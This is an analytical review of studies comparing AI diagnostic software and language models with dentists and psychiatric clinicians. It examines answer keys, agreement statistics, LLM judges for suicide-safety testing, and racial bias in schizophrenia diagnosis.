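Saravi, Shavlokhova and colleagues (2026) were more careful than Pearl in *Development and external validation of an AI pipeline for automated estimation*. They built software that counts decayed, missing and filled teeth on panoramic X-rays, which show the whole jaw, and tested it on 100 X-rays from a hospital in Düsseldorf. Two dentists first practiced on a shared set of images, then counted independently. The answer key was the average of their counts, rounded to a whole number.

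| Measure | Between the two dentists | Software and the dentists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Total count, ICC | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Total count, average error in teeth | 2.13 | 2.38 |
| Filled teeth, correlation | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Missing teeth, correlation | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| Decayed teeth, correlation | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Comparing the software with the dentists' average makes it look better than it should on the total, nearly as good as a dentist, because the average varies less than one dentist's count. Compared with each dentist separately, the software was off by an average of 3.00 and 2.73 teeth, while the dentists differed from each other by an average of 2.13. Only the difference between 3.00 and 2.13 was statistically significant. The software's total exactly matched the dentists' average on 19% of the X-rays, while the two dentists' totals matched each other on 42%.

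For decayed teeth, the software seems to have done twice as well as the dentists, with a correlation of 0.34 against their 0.16. But this comparison has the same problem, because the software was compared with the average of two dentists, which is more reliable than the single dentist each of them was compared with. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.16 between the dentists limits the software's correlation with their average to about 0.53, the square root of 0.32 / 1.16. The software's correlation with a single dentist would be about 0.26, which reduces its apparent lead from 0.18 to 0.10.

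Saravi and colleagues put the ceiling lower, at about 0.44. Both figures are very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the dentists' correlation is 0.00 to 0.32, so the ceiling could be anywhere from zero to about 0.70. The difference between the software's 0.34 and the dentists' 0.16 was not statistically significant.

Saravi and colleagues conclude that the decay count is unreliable for both dentists and software. Panoramic X-rays show many lesions poorly, and the two dentists' counts agreed so little that their average was close to noise. The software also counted an average of 0.83 more decayed teeth per X-ray than the dentists did. The researchers attribute this partly to training data labelled with a looser definition of decay. They did not examine the patients, so they could not tell how many of the additional teeth the software counted were really decayed.

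The overall ICC hides this weakness because fillings and gaps are much easier to see, and patients differ widely in how many they have. Errors can also cancel out. In 21% of the X-rays, the software's total was within one tooth of the key even though at least one of its separate counts of decayed, missing and filled teeth was off by two or more.

An earlier version of the software shows that a high ICC can be misleading. It didn't identify which tooth was which, so it often counted wisdom teeth in place of missing ones. It overlooked tooth loss in 13 of the 26 patients who had any, yet its ICC was 0.90, slightly above the dentists' 0.88. The later version detected tooth loss in all 26, but its ICC fell to 0.84, partly because it reported missing teeth in 15 patients who had none.

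### When one dentist trains the machine

Tichý, Kunt and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs*, compared software with four experts with more than 15 years of experience each, three novices with less than five, and the experienced dentist who had marked the nearly 4,000 X-rays used to train the software. All of them marked decay on the same 100 new bitewings. The four experts and the dentist who had marked the training X-rays each marked between 241 and 425 lesions.

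The researchers compared every pair of readers and counted the marks that had no match. The software had 89 unmatched marks with its trainer, fewer than with anyone else. The worst-matched pair of experts had 228. According to the study's abstract, the software had fewer mismatches on average than every dentist except its trainer, but in the full results two other experts also had slightly fewer than the software.

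Counting raw mismatches penalizes readers who mark a lot, so positive agreement is a fairer measure. The software and its trainer made 525 marks between them, with 89 mismatches, so their positive agreement is 1 − 89/525, or 0.83. The software's positive agreement with the four experts who had no part in its training averages 0.75, and those four average 0.73 among themselves. By this measure, the software agreed with experienced dentists about as well as they agreed with each other.

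Tichý and colleagues also made an answer key from the lesions that most of the experts had marked, always leaving out the expert they were scoring. The software had 73 mismatches with this key. The dentist who trained it had 44, one other expert had 59, and the rest had between 77 and 136. Since the trainer's own marks were left out, having so few mismatches suggests that this dentist's habits were typical of the group, and software that copied them would also do well.

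The researchers acknowledge that pairwise comparisons measure agreement rather than correctness. They still conclude that the software could improve accuracy, which their experiment can't show.

They also warn that many studies take the answer key from the same experts who labeled the training data. In one of their examples, a study by Cantu and colleagues, software detected 75% of the decay and dentists detected 36%. Some of that gap may be real, but some may come from different definitions of decay.

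### Leaving out the cases that humans disagree on

Another way to deal with disagreement is to exclude the cases on which observers disagree, as *Validation of artificial intelligence application for dental caries diagnosis* (2024) did in the last of its four phases. Two observers and the Diagnocat software first assessed 323 teeth. Four months later, the observers read the X-rays again with Diagnocat's help, and the software then reassessed them.

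Scoring software only on the tooth surfaces where observers agree can raise its score without any change in the software. Suppose two observers and the software each read 800 easy surfaces with 95% accuracy and 200 hard ones with 60% accuracy, with independent errors. The software would agree with each observer on about 83% of all the surfaces. The observers would agree with each other on about 828 surfaces, and the software would match them on about 90% of those.

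The effect of excluding disputed cases from a real study can be hard to predict. In the bitewing study by Giannakopoulos and colleagues, the two experts initially disagreed on 62 surfaces. Excluding these would have changed Diagnocat's accuracy from 91.6% to between 91.3% and 95.5%, depending on how many of its 129 errors were on those surfaces.

Excluding cases where the observers disagreed also makes them look perfectly consistent, since their kappa on the remaining cases must be 1. The study reports kappas as high as 1 across its phases. Diagnocat's apparent performance varied a lot between phases, with sensitivity ranging from 0.51 to 0.76 and specificity from 0.88 to 0.97.

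Szabo, Orhan and colleagues give more detail in an earlier manuscript with the same title, which covers 302 teeth. One observer was a fifth-year dental student and the other a radiologist with more than ten years of experience. The researchers treated the radiologist's readings as the truth when calculating sensitivity and specificity. They concluded that the software was not yet reliable enough to diagnose decay on its own. Four of the eight authors worked for Diagnocat.

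### Four readers and a separate panel

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs*, had four dentists in Taiwan agree on the reference findings for a set of X-rays and tested four other dentists, who independently read 118 of them. The software had been trained on Dutch X-rays labeled by different dentists, so it could not have learned the Taiwanese panel's personal habits.

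| Finding | Readers' sensitivity | Software's sensitivity | Readers' specificity | Software's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 41% | 56% | 99% | 95% |
| Dark areas at root tips | 26% | 94% | 99.5% | 97% |

The software found more of the decay than the average reader but also raised more false alarms, so it may simply have had a lower threshold for reporting decay. If the bell-curve model holds, an average reader who lowered their threshold until their specificity matched the software's would find about 66% of the decay, compared with the software's 56%.

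Caution explains the result for root tips less well, because on the same assumption, readers who matched the software's specificity would still find only about half of the dark areas. The software clearly agreed with this panel much more than the readers did. But its advantage may not hold elsewhere, since it found only about 55% of such areas in the Dutch and Brazilian test sets, which had a different panel.

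Wang and colleagues also compared the software's kappa with the readers' average kappa with each other, which was 0.47 for decay and 0.38 for root tips. They report that the software's kappa was comparable for seven of eight findings but significantly lower for decay. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the software was tested on X-rays from three countries and the readers saw only Taiwanese ones. On the 118 X-rays the readers saw, the software's kappa for decay, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.46, almost the same as the readers' 0.47.

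Software may be better or worse than dentists even when a study finds no significant difference between them. The 95% confidence interval for the readers' kappa on root tips ran from 0.15 to 0.61, so the study could have missed a large difference in either direction.

*DentVLM* (Meng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer type of model that combines images with language to answer questions about dental photographs and X-rays. The model outperformed 13 junior dentists on 21 of 36 diagnostic tasks and 12 senior dentists on 12 of them. Four dentists with more than eight years of experience wrote the answer key, while the senior dentists in the comparison needed only more than three. The results therefore measure how well the model matched those four dentists rather than how often it was right, though it may still be very useful where dentists are scarce.

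### Consistency is easier to show than accuracy

Of these studies, the one by Tichý and colleagues best supports the claim that software agrees with dentists as closely as dentists agree with each other. Researchers can test this claim without knowing which diagnoses are correct, but they need to compare the software with one dentist at a time, using the same X-rays and statistic as when they compare dentists with each other. They should also leave out any dentist who helped train the software. If the two levels of agreement differ only slightly, the confidence interval for the difference should be narrow enough to rule out a large one.

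"Consistent" can also mean that a reader gives the same answer twice. Most image-reading software does this automatically when given the same file again, so a better test is whether it gives the same answer for two slightly different X-rays of the same tooth. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues have published a dataset that would allow this test, with 227 extracted teeth X-rayed from five angles.

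To show that its software is more accurate than dentists, a company would need an answer key that doesn't depend on dentists reading the same X-rays. The same dataset includes micro-CT scans, so a company could have its software and a large group of dentists read the X-rays, then check both against the scans. It would need to compare them at the same specificity or by their full ROC curves. According to Szabo and colleagues, Devito and colleagues compared software with human observers on X-rays of extracted teeth in 2008, and the software detected decay better.

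*From remote screening to precision prevention* describes a randomized trial with 200 X-rays in which AI had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 84% and 88% for human readers. Higher scores on both measures would rule out the explanation that the AI was merely readier to report disease, but the answer key used to score both could still be wrong. The AI's overall accuracy was three percentage points higher, or about six X-rays if each counted once, which is a small lead even if the answer key was perfect.

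Reading X-rays of extracted teeth differs considerably from reading a patient's X-rays, and Tichý and colleagues warn that tests on extracted teeth may overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. Software that beat dentists on these tests would still need testing on patients, ideally including some whose dentists already planned to open the suspected teeth.

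## Language models compared with psychiatric clinicians

Psychiatric diagnoses can't be checked against a physical test, so researchers compare language models with clinicians. The claim that a model "matches clinicians" can mean that it scores as well as they do against a panel's answer key, that it reproduces the diagnosis in a patient's records, or that it disagrees with clinicians no more than they disagree with each other.

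### Three acted interviews

The German study by Lenz and colleagues is the most detailed of these comparisons. One trained actor played three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, and improvised each interview with a psychiatrist for about half an hour. The 108 clinicians each watched one to three of the videos and filled in the 100-symptom form. About 71% of them were doctors still in specialist training, and their median experience in psychiatry was three years. The ten language models were given only transcripts of the interviews.

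The three experts who wrote the answer key also contribute to the rating system's manual and teach its use. They rated each video separately, then discussed it until they agreed on every symptom, which took about three hours per video. The clinicians had to finish within 15 minutes of the video's end.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the highest accuracy, and the researchers chose GPT-5.1 for the main comparison:

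| Interview | Clinicians' average (range) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1's percentile among clinicians | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% (36–89%) | 81% | 54th | 89% |
| Mania | 68% (37–83%) | 76% | 93rd | 77% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% (36–79%) | 60% | 62nd | 65% |
| All three | 68% (36–89%) | 72% | 64th | 77% |

The model's lead was largest for mania, with a p-value of 0.03. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.017, so none of the differences was statistically significant. The 72% is probably inflated too, since they tried ten models in several configurations and chose the best one using the same three interviews. The ten models averaged 61% with the manual's definitions in the prompt and 63% without them, both below the clinicians' average.

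The last column of the table comes from the study's count of errors. If the clinicians who watched a video had voted on each symptom, they would have made 69 errors in 300 ratings, compared with 84 for GPT-5.1. The model did slightly better than the average clinician but worse than the clinicians as a group. Much of the average clinician's shortfall was random error, which voting removes. GPT-5.1 already had some of this advantage because its answers were a majority vote over three runs.

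### Different mistakes

The clinicians and the model tended to make different kinds of errors:

| Error, compared with the answer key | Clinicians' most common answer | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Called a symptom present or absent when the key said "not assessable" | 44 | 33 |
| Called a symptom "not assessable" when the key said present or absent | 5 | 37 |
| Called an absent symptom present | 14 | 9 |
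| Called a present symptom absent | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 84 |

Lenz and colleagues conclude that clinicians infer too much from limited evidence and that the model is more conservative. This describes the difference fairly, but the model also made 33 errors by giving a definite answer where the experts thought there wasn't enough information.

The model was cautious partly because it worked from transcripts. Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and odd mannerisms, have to be seen. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" for 17 of the 27 ratings of these symptoms, while individual clinicians did so about 4% of the time. That answer is sensible for a transcript, but it is usually marked wrong because the answer key was based on video. Excluding these symptoms raised the model's accuracy to 85% for depression, 81% for mania and 66% for schizophrenia. The main comparison therefore probably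 understates how well the model used the information it had.

The answer key may have helped the model in other ways. Whether an interview gives enough information to rate a symptom depends partly on the rating system's rules, and people who teach those rules may apply them more strictly than a busy resident does. Most of the clinicians' errors were in judging whether there was enough information, and 82% of the clinicians were not certified in the system. GPT-5.1 had the definitions in its prompt, although removing them lowered its accuracy only from 72% to 70%. A clinician had also briefed the actor on the relevant definitions, so the acted symptoms may have fit the manual better than a real patient's would.

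In this study, matching clinicians means filling in a symptom form about as well as a typical early-career clinician, as judged by the people who teach the form. Nobody made a diagnosis, and three performances by one actor are too few to show how the model would do with other patients.

### The model as a tiebreaker

Lenz and colleagues also simulated using the model to settle disagreements. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. The pairs disagreed on 35.5% of ratings, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing the final answer:

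| Interview | Random choice between the two | Board-certified clinician decides | GPT-5.1 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

The model beat random choice by about 21 percentage points on average. Because this gain applies only to the disputed ratings, the model would raise a pair's overall accuracy by roughly seven points (0.21 × 0.355), about as much as a board-certified clinician would.

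Choosing at random between two clinicians who disagree is a very weak baseline, because at most one of them is right and so the choice can't be right more than half the time on average. A third ordinary clinician would be a more useful comparison. If most clinicians are right about a symptom, a third one will usually be right too, so some of the model's benefit may come from having another opinion. The comparison with board-certified clinicians is also unreliable, because only three of them rated the schizophrenia video. Since no clinician saw the model's answers, the simulation can't show whether they would have accepted its good advice and rejected the bad.

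### Two written cases of schizophrenia

In *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) gave nine language models two written cases, one of obvious schizophrenia-spectrum illness and one of a subtler form. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, diagnosed both correctly. The three smallest got the obvious case right but mistook the subtler one for depression.

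The human comparison came from an earlier test of 30 psychiatrists with international reputations in this field. A third of them diagnosed both cases correctly, according to *Clinical Activity and Psychopathological Knowledge Are Related to Real-World Performance*. The original report, *Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2024), which Raballo co-wrote, gives their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.08.

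That kappa is hard to interpret because both cases were meant to fall within the schizophrenia spectrum, and kappa tends toward zero when nearly every case has the same diagnosis. The accuracy figure is more informative, and it fits Boberg and colleagues' finding that doctors were least accurate on schizophrenia-spectrum cases.

Two cases are too few to support Raballo and colleagues' suggestion that a model diagnoses schizophrenia as well as the best third of leading psychiatrists. A model that diagnosed 70% of such cases correctly would get both right about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The cases were freely available online from 2024, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them and their answers.

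The answer key is also open to question. Matching the best psychiatrists in this study means giving the same two diagnoses as the key, but two-thirds of leading specialists missed at least one of them. They may be poor diagnosticians, or the written cases may leave out something they would normally ask about, which the study can't rule out.

### Records written with a diagnosis in mind

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, tested three models on far more cases, all from real patients. They gave the models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six Chinese psychiatric centers and asked for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly for 71.7% of patients, GLM-4-Plus for 69.3% and GPT-3.5 for 68.8%.

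An attending psychiatrist wrote each admission note, and a senior doctor confirmed the discharge diagnosis. It is unclear from the study whether the same psychiatrist also made the discharge diagnosis. But the note and the diagnosis came from the same hospital stay, and even a different doctor would probably have read the note.

Working from a psychiatrist's note makes it easier for a model to agree with the psychiatrist, because the note reflects the psychiatrist's view of the case. Suppose a psychiatrist mistakes a patient's mania for schizophrenia. The note may describe in detail the voices the patient hears and barely mention that the patient has hardly slept for a week. If colleagues accept the diagnosis, it becomes the reference answer, and a model that reads the note and answers "schizophrenia" is scored as correct.

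The model's errors are therefore not independent of errors in the discharge diagnoses used to score it, although the usual ceiling on measured accuracy assumes they are. If psychiatrists' first impressions were right for 80% of patients and always became the discharge diagnosis, a model that was always right would score 80%. A model that could infer the psychiatrist's impression from 90% of notes, whether or not the impression was right, would score 90%, even though its diagnosis might be right for as few as 72% of patients.

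Sun and colleagues removed the admission diagnosis from each note but left in the names of drugs. They acknowledge that lithium and clozapine in particular could reveal the diagnosis, since doctors use lithium mainly for bipolar disorder and clozapine mainly for schizophrenia. They found no phrases that consistently revealed the diagnosis in a sample of cases and concluded that the effect was probably limited. Running the models again without the drug names would have been a better check.

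The study also excluded 2,896 of the original 12,819 cases because the records were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear, which probably removed many of the hardest patients. Its kappa of 0.82 measures how well pairs of psychiatrists agreed on whether a model's answer matched the discharge diagnosis, which is a much easier task than agreeing on a diagnosis.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human benchmark. The admission diagnoses they deleted would be an obvious one. GPT-4's 71.7% would look poor if those diagnoses matched the discharge diagnosis 95% of the time, but good if they matched 70% of the time. Without that comparison, the result shows only that GPT-4 could often infer a hospital's discharge diagnosis from its notes.

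In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by having two psychiatrists diagnose 1,048 anonymized Romanian hospital notes from the text alone. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements. The answer key did not use the hospital's own diagnosis, although the notes could still reflect what the original clinician believed. When both psychiatrists thought a note contained enough information, they chose the same diagnostic code 79.9% of the time and the same broad group of disorders 89.5% of the time. The nine models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were less accurate on the notes on which the psychiatrists had disagreed.

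Most of the models also diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the experts considered insufficient, even when the prompt allowed them to decline. This looks like the opposite of GPT-5.1's caution in the German study, but the tasks were different, and a model may often rate single symptoms "not assessable" and still diagnose too early. The experts' judgments were also uncertain, since by the study's counts, when one psychiatrist found a note insufficient, the other agreed only about 65% of the time.

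### Interviews with real patients

Several newer studies use transcripts of real interviews. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, models read 678 transcripts from 373 people, most of whom researchers had judged to be at high risk of psychosis. Llama 3.3 70B identified 93% of the high-risk cases but also flagged 42% of the others. Its symptom scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.75 with the researchers' scores.

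*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* reports a similar figure, 0.73, for patients at risk of schizophrenia and compares it with 0.70 between human raters in a different study. The two figures may not be comparable, so they may not show that the model did as well as a person. The 0.73 is probably the reliability of the model's and the human's scores averaged together. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.58, and an intraclass correlation for single ratings can't be higher than that, but the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.73 for the average of two ratings that correlate at 0.58 (1.16 / 1.58). The type of intraclass correlation behind the 0.70 is unknown.

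Questions that reveal what the interviewer suspects may also influence a model that reads the transcript, as they may influence a clinician who observes the interview. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested this by giving models only the interviewer's side of depression interviews. The models' median AUC was 0.59, a little better than chance. The effect could matter more when models are scored against the interviewer's own rating. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, for example, compares models with ratings that clinicians made during interviews with 101 cancer patients.

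Lin mainly found that the result depends heavily on the choice of model and prompt. He combined 11 openly available models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters, then applied each to 189 interviews. He checked their ratings against a questionnaire in which participants reported their own symptoms, so accuracy here means agreement with the participants, not with a clinician.

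The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while lasting differences between participants explained 10.5%. On average, two raters that each had an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on whether to flag a participant in 40% of cases. Some of the 880 combinations were odd, but 44 that Lin considered clinically defensible still disagreed on 31% of participants.

Most of this disagreement came from different thresholds. Typical versions of two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC, but Qwen would flag 24 of 100 people and Mistral would flag 80. About 30 of the 100 reported enough symptoms to count as positive. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

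A clinic that used one model with fixed settings wouldn't see this disagreement. Its ratings might look consistent, but they would all share that model's bias. Lin found that resetting the thresholds with 40 participants' questionnaires cut the disagreement from 40% to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which people to flag, which better thresholds can't fix.

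In all these transcript studies, someone else had done the interviewing, and models seem to do worse when they must ask the questions themselves. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts conduct psychiatric consultations in a virtual environment. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. But the best models scored higher than the experts for expressing empathy and for the appropriateness of their treatment plans. In a more realistic study, *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), a model interviewed 101 people, and two psychologists assessed the interviews and the diagnoses that the transcripts supported.

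### Suicide risk in invented journal entries

Some mental health apps ask patients to keep a journal, and a company could use a language model to check the entries for signs of suicidal thoughts. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 125 synthetic entries. Five clinicians rated the suicide risk in each entry as none, low, moderate or high, and rated their own confidence.

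The study reports 56% exact agreement between the clinicians and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. With chance agreement near 30%, that kappa would mean that pairs of clinicians agreed on about 68% of entries, so the 56% may reflect a stricter definition than pairwise agreement.

The clinicians agreed more when they were more confident. Kappa was 0.12 for the 42 entries on which they were least confident, 0.63 for the 62 in the middle and 1 for the 21 on which they were most confident. They evidently knew which entries were hard, so an app could reasonably send hard entries to more than one person.

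A combination of five OpenAI models chose the same risk level as the clinicians' consensus for 65.6% of entries. This doesn't show that the models are better than the clinicians, because a consensus contains less noise than the individual ratings behind the 56%. When the researchers merged the four levels into "intervene" and "do not intervene," the models matched the consensus on 92% of entries, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. The ten mismatches were three missed cases and seven false alarms. Seven of the ten were among the entries on which the clinicians were least confident.

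Merging the levels also hid a difference in how many entries were rated no risk. The clinicians put 55 entries in that group and the models only 31, but any of the clinicians' no-risk entries that the models rated low risk didn't count as disagreements.

GPT-4o Mini, one of the five models, had written the entries. It may have detected signs of distress more easily because it had generated them, and real patients may express distress less clearly. Holley and colleagues also note that clinicians' predictions of suicidal thoughts are often no better than chance. A model that matches clinicians' ratings could therefore save them a lot of reading without being good at finding patients in danger.

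### Grading the chatbot, not the patient

VERA-MH is a safety test for chatbots that people may turn to when they are suicidal. A language model plays the user, a chatbot replies, and a second language model, called the judge, grades the replies. The judge checks, for example, whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and pointed the user to human help, but it doesn't diagnose anyone.

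To validate the judge, GPT-4o, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Three clinicians graded each conversation, using the same detailed scoring guide as the judge. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and their consensus. Comparing the judge with a consensus favors it, so the researchers also calculated alpha with the judge as an extra rater alongside the clinicians, which gave 0.76.

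Alpha could have stayed almost unchanged even if the judge had been a somewhat worse rater than the clinicians, because half of the pairs among three clinicians and one judge consist only of clinicians. The raw counts are a more direct comparison. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 ratings, and the judge disagreed with individual clinicians on 232 of 1,350. This is good evidence that the judge agreed with these clinicians as well as they agreed with each other.

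These results don't establish that the judge could replace clinicians elsewhere. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and had trained together on the scoring guide. Other clinicians might define a safe reply differently. The six also found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic.

Overall agreement can also hide the most serious errors, as it did for the dentist who called every tooth surface healthy. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as judges each missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings that clinicians had classed by consensus as potentially very harmful.

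The risk grows if a developer uses the judge's scores to choose between versions of a chatbot, as Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) explain in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. The developer may then keep selecting versions whose mistakes the judge misses, while the scores rise. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing the chosen version with clinicians who didn't help develop the judge and don't know its scores.

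### What happened to the patients afterwards

None of these comparisons followed patients to see whether the model's diagnosis or the clinician's better predicted the course of their illness. The actor and the simulated users had no real illness to follow, and the reference diagnoses for the Chinese patients used no information from after discharge.

Follow-up would be most useful where first diagnoses often change. *Diagnostic Stability of ICD/DSM First Episode Psychosis Diagnoses* combined 42 studies of people with a first episode of psychosis, followed for an average of 4.5 years. About 90% of those first diagnosed with schizophrenia kept the diagnosis, compared with 56% for brief psychotic disorders and 36% for unspecified psychosis. Many people who ended up with a schizophrenia diagnosis had started with a different one. Clinicians often fail to identify these people at the first episode,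 but a model that could do so would be scored as wrong in a study that treated the clinicians' first diagnosis as the correct answer.

A later diagnosis is still an opinion, and a psychiatrist who has read the earlier one may repeat it. Researchers could reduce this problem by hiding both the original diagnosis and the model's from the later assessors. Because a model could match clinicians on every measure in these studies without affecting whether patients recover, researchers could also test whether patients do better when the model's diagnosis guides their treatment, ideally by randomly assigning them to care with or without it.

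## When a system can be called less biased than clinicians

A language model could match clinicians overall and still miss an illness more often in one group of patients than in another. Clinicians may do this too, so some researchers have asked whether AI is less biased than clinicians.

Group bias means that patients with the same condition receive different diagnoses because of their race, sex, social class or other group membership. Noise also makes a clinician's diagnoses vary, but without favoring any group. A higher rate of diagnosis in one group isn't necessarily bias, because the disease may be more common in that group. A dentist who misses half the decay in every group has set the threshold for diagnosis too high, which harms patients but isn't group bias.

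Even a real difference in detection between groups needs an explanation before anyone calls it bias. For example, one group may come to the clinic earlier, with milder disease that is harder to spot.

### Clinicians who share a bias agree

Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups see the same clinicians, and 200 in each group have a certain illness. The clinicians find 80% of the cases in group A and 50% in group B, and never diagnose the illness in a patient who doesn't have it. If they all miss the same patients, their kappa is 1 (perfect agreement) in both groups, so measuring their agreement does not reveal the bias.

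If two clinicians instead miss patients independently, kappa is 0.76 in group A and 0.44 in group B. That gap might be a reason to investigate, but kappa also changes with prevalence and false alarms, so the gap alone can't show bias.

Suppose researchers score two diagnostic systems by treating these clinicians' diagnoses as correct. One system always gives the true diagnosis, and the other copies the clinicians exactly.

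| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the illness | 200 | 200 |
| Patients the clinicians diagnose | 160 | 100 |
| Perfect machine's apparent false alarms | 40 of 840 (5%) | 100 of 900 (11%) |
| Copying machine's apparent false alarms | 0 of 840 | 0 of 900 |

Judged against clinicians' labels, the perfect machine seems to over-diagnose group B at more than twice the rate of group A, while the copying machine appears to make no errors in either group. A developer who equalized the perfect machine's false-alarm rates would have to make it stop diagnosing about 57 patients in group B who are ill. A company that checks its device separately for each group, but against clinicians' labels, could make the same mistake.

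A system can also be less biased than clinicians without being better at diagnosis. A system that found 50% of the cases in both groups would have no group bias, but it would find fewer cases than these clinicians in group A and no more in group B.

### Why clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black Americans

Clinicians in the United States diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black people than in white people. Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, pooled 19 estimates and found that the odds of a diagnosis were about twice as high for Black people (odds ratio 2.07, 95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.61). The estimates varied widely, and most of the studies relied on diagnoses from hospital records or databases. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from misdiagnosis and how much from a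 real difference in how common the illness is.

Some of the best evidence of misdiagnosis comes from hiding the patient's race. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) describes an earlier experiment by Strakowski and colleagues with 79 patients who had mood disorders according to an expert consensus. Assessors who knew the patients' race diagnosed schizophrenia-spectrum disorders more often than experts who read transcripts of the same interviews with racial cues removed. Only the assessors recorded more of certain psychotic symptoms in Black patients than in white ones. A transcript also hides tone of voice and behavior, but it isn't obvious why losing those cues would matter more for Black patients.

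A later study of 610 patients at six sites is harder to interpret. Experts who didn't know the patients' race gave Black and white patients similar ratings for depression and mania, but rated Black patients higher for hallucinations and delusions. This could mean that clinicians gave psychotic symptoms too much weight in Black patients, or that these patients had more of them.

*A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* used records from outpatient clinics in New Jersey that screened patients for depression regardless of diagnosis. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) screened positive for at least moderately severe depression, compared with 2 of 80 white patients (3%). Clinicians may therefore have overlooked mood disorders in some of the Black patients. But the finding is based on only ten patients who screened positive on a questionnaire,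 and these clinics did not show the usual racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses, which were given to 7.2% of Black patients and 7.6% of white patients.

Other evidence suggests that part of the gap in schizophrenia diagnoses between Black and White patients is real. If the gap came only from careless interviewing, standardized interviews should shrink it. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined earlier studies to test this. According to *The weaponization of medicine*, the meta-analysis found no significant reduction but couldn't rule out a small one. This isn't decisive, because an interviewer with a fixed list of questions still sees the patient and has to judge the answers.

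Hospital records also leave out people who never seek care. Anglin, Olfson and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* by using a national household survey in which clinicians gave standardized interviews to 4,764 adults. They found schizophrenia-spectrum disorders in 4.1% of Black adults and 1.2% of white adults. After they adjusted for neighborhood social disadvantage, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

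Neighborhoods may explain only part of the gap. The adjustment lowered the odds ratio from 3.49 to 2.49, which is about a quarter of the gap on the logarithmic scale that such models use. The confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.63 to 9.90, so the survey was too small to show how much of the gap remains. The adjustment also can't show whether the diagnoses were right, since the clinicians could presumably tell the race of the people they interviewed.

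Both explanations are probably partly true, and researchers who think the difference is real don't deny that misdiagnosis occurs. Mark Olfson, who co-authored the survey, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that neighborhood inequities may explain a meaningful part of the gap. He also warned that clinicians tend to diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with mood or trauma-related symptoms.

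Any misdiagnosis of this kind would carry over into an answer key based on clinicians' diagnoses. Since nobody knows how large the error is, researchers can't simply correct the key.

### Changing only the patient's group

A vignette experiment doesn't need an answer key. Researchers write a case, make versions that differ only in the patient's group, and randomly assign each clinician one version. If the average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the group label must be the cause. Clinicians usually see only one version because anyone who saw both could guess the experiment's purpose.

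A language model can answer every version in separate sessions, but it may also answer differently when it gets the same version twice. Researchers therefore need to measure this noise before they attribute a change in its answer to the label. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical language models, addresses this problem.

A label can also carry information about risk. If a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely in someone with schizophrenia as in someone without it, the prevalence figures from the household survey imply that the chance of schizophrenia is about 30% for a Black patient and 11% for a white one. A clinician who reasoned this way would be using statistics correctly but would miss schizophrenia more often in white patients who have it, which is still group bias. And if biased diagnoses had inflated the prevalence figure for Black people, this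 reasoning would repeat that bias in new diagnoses.

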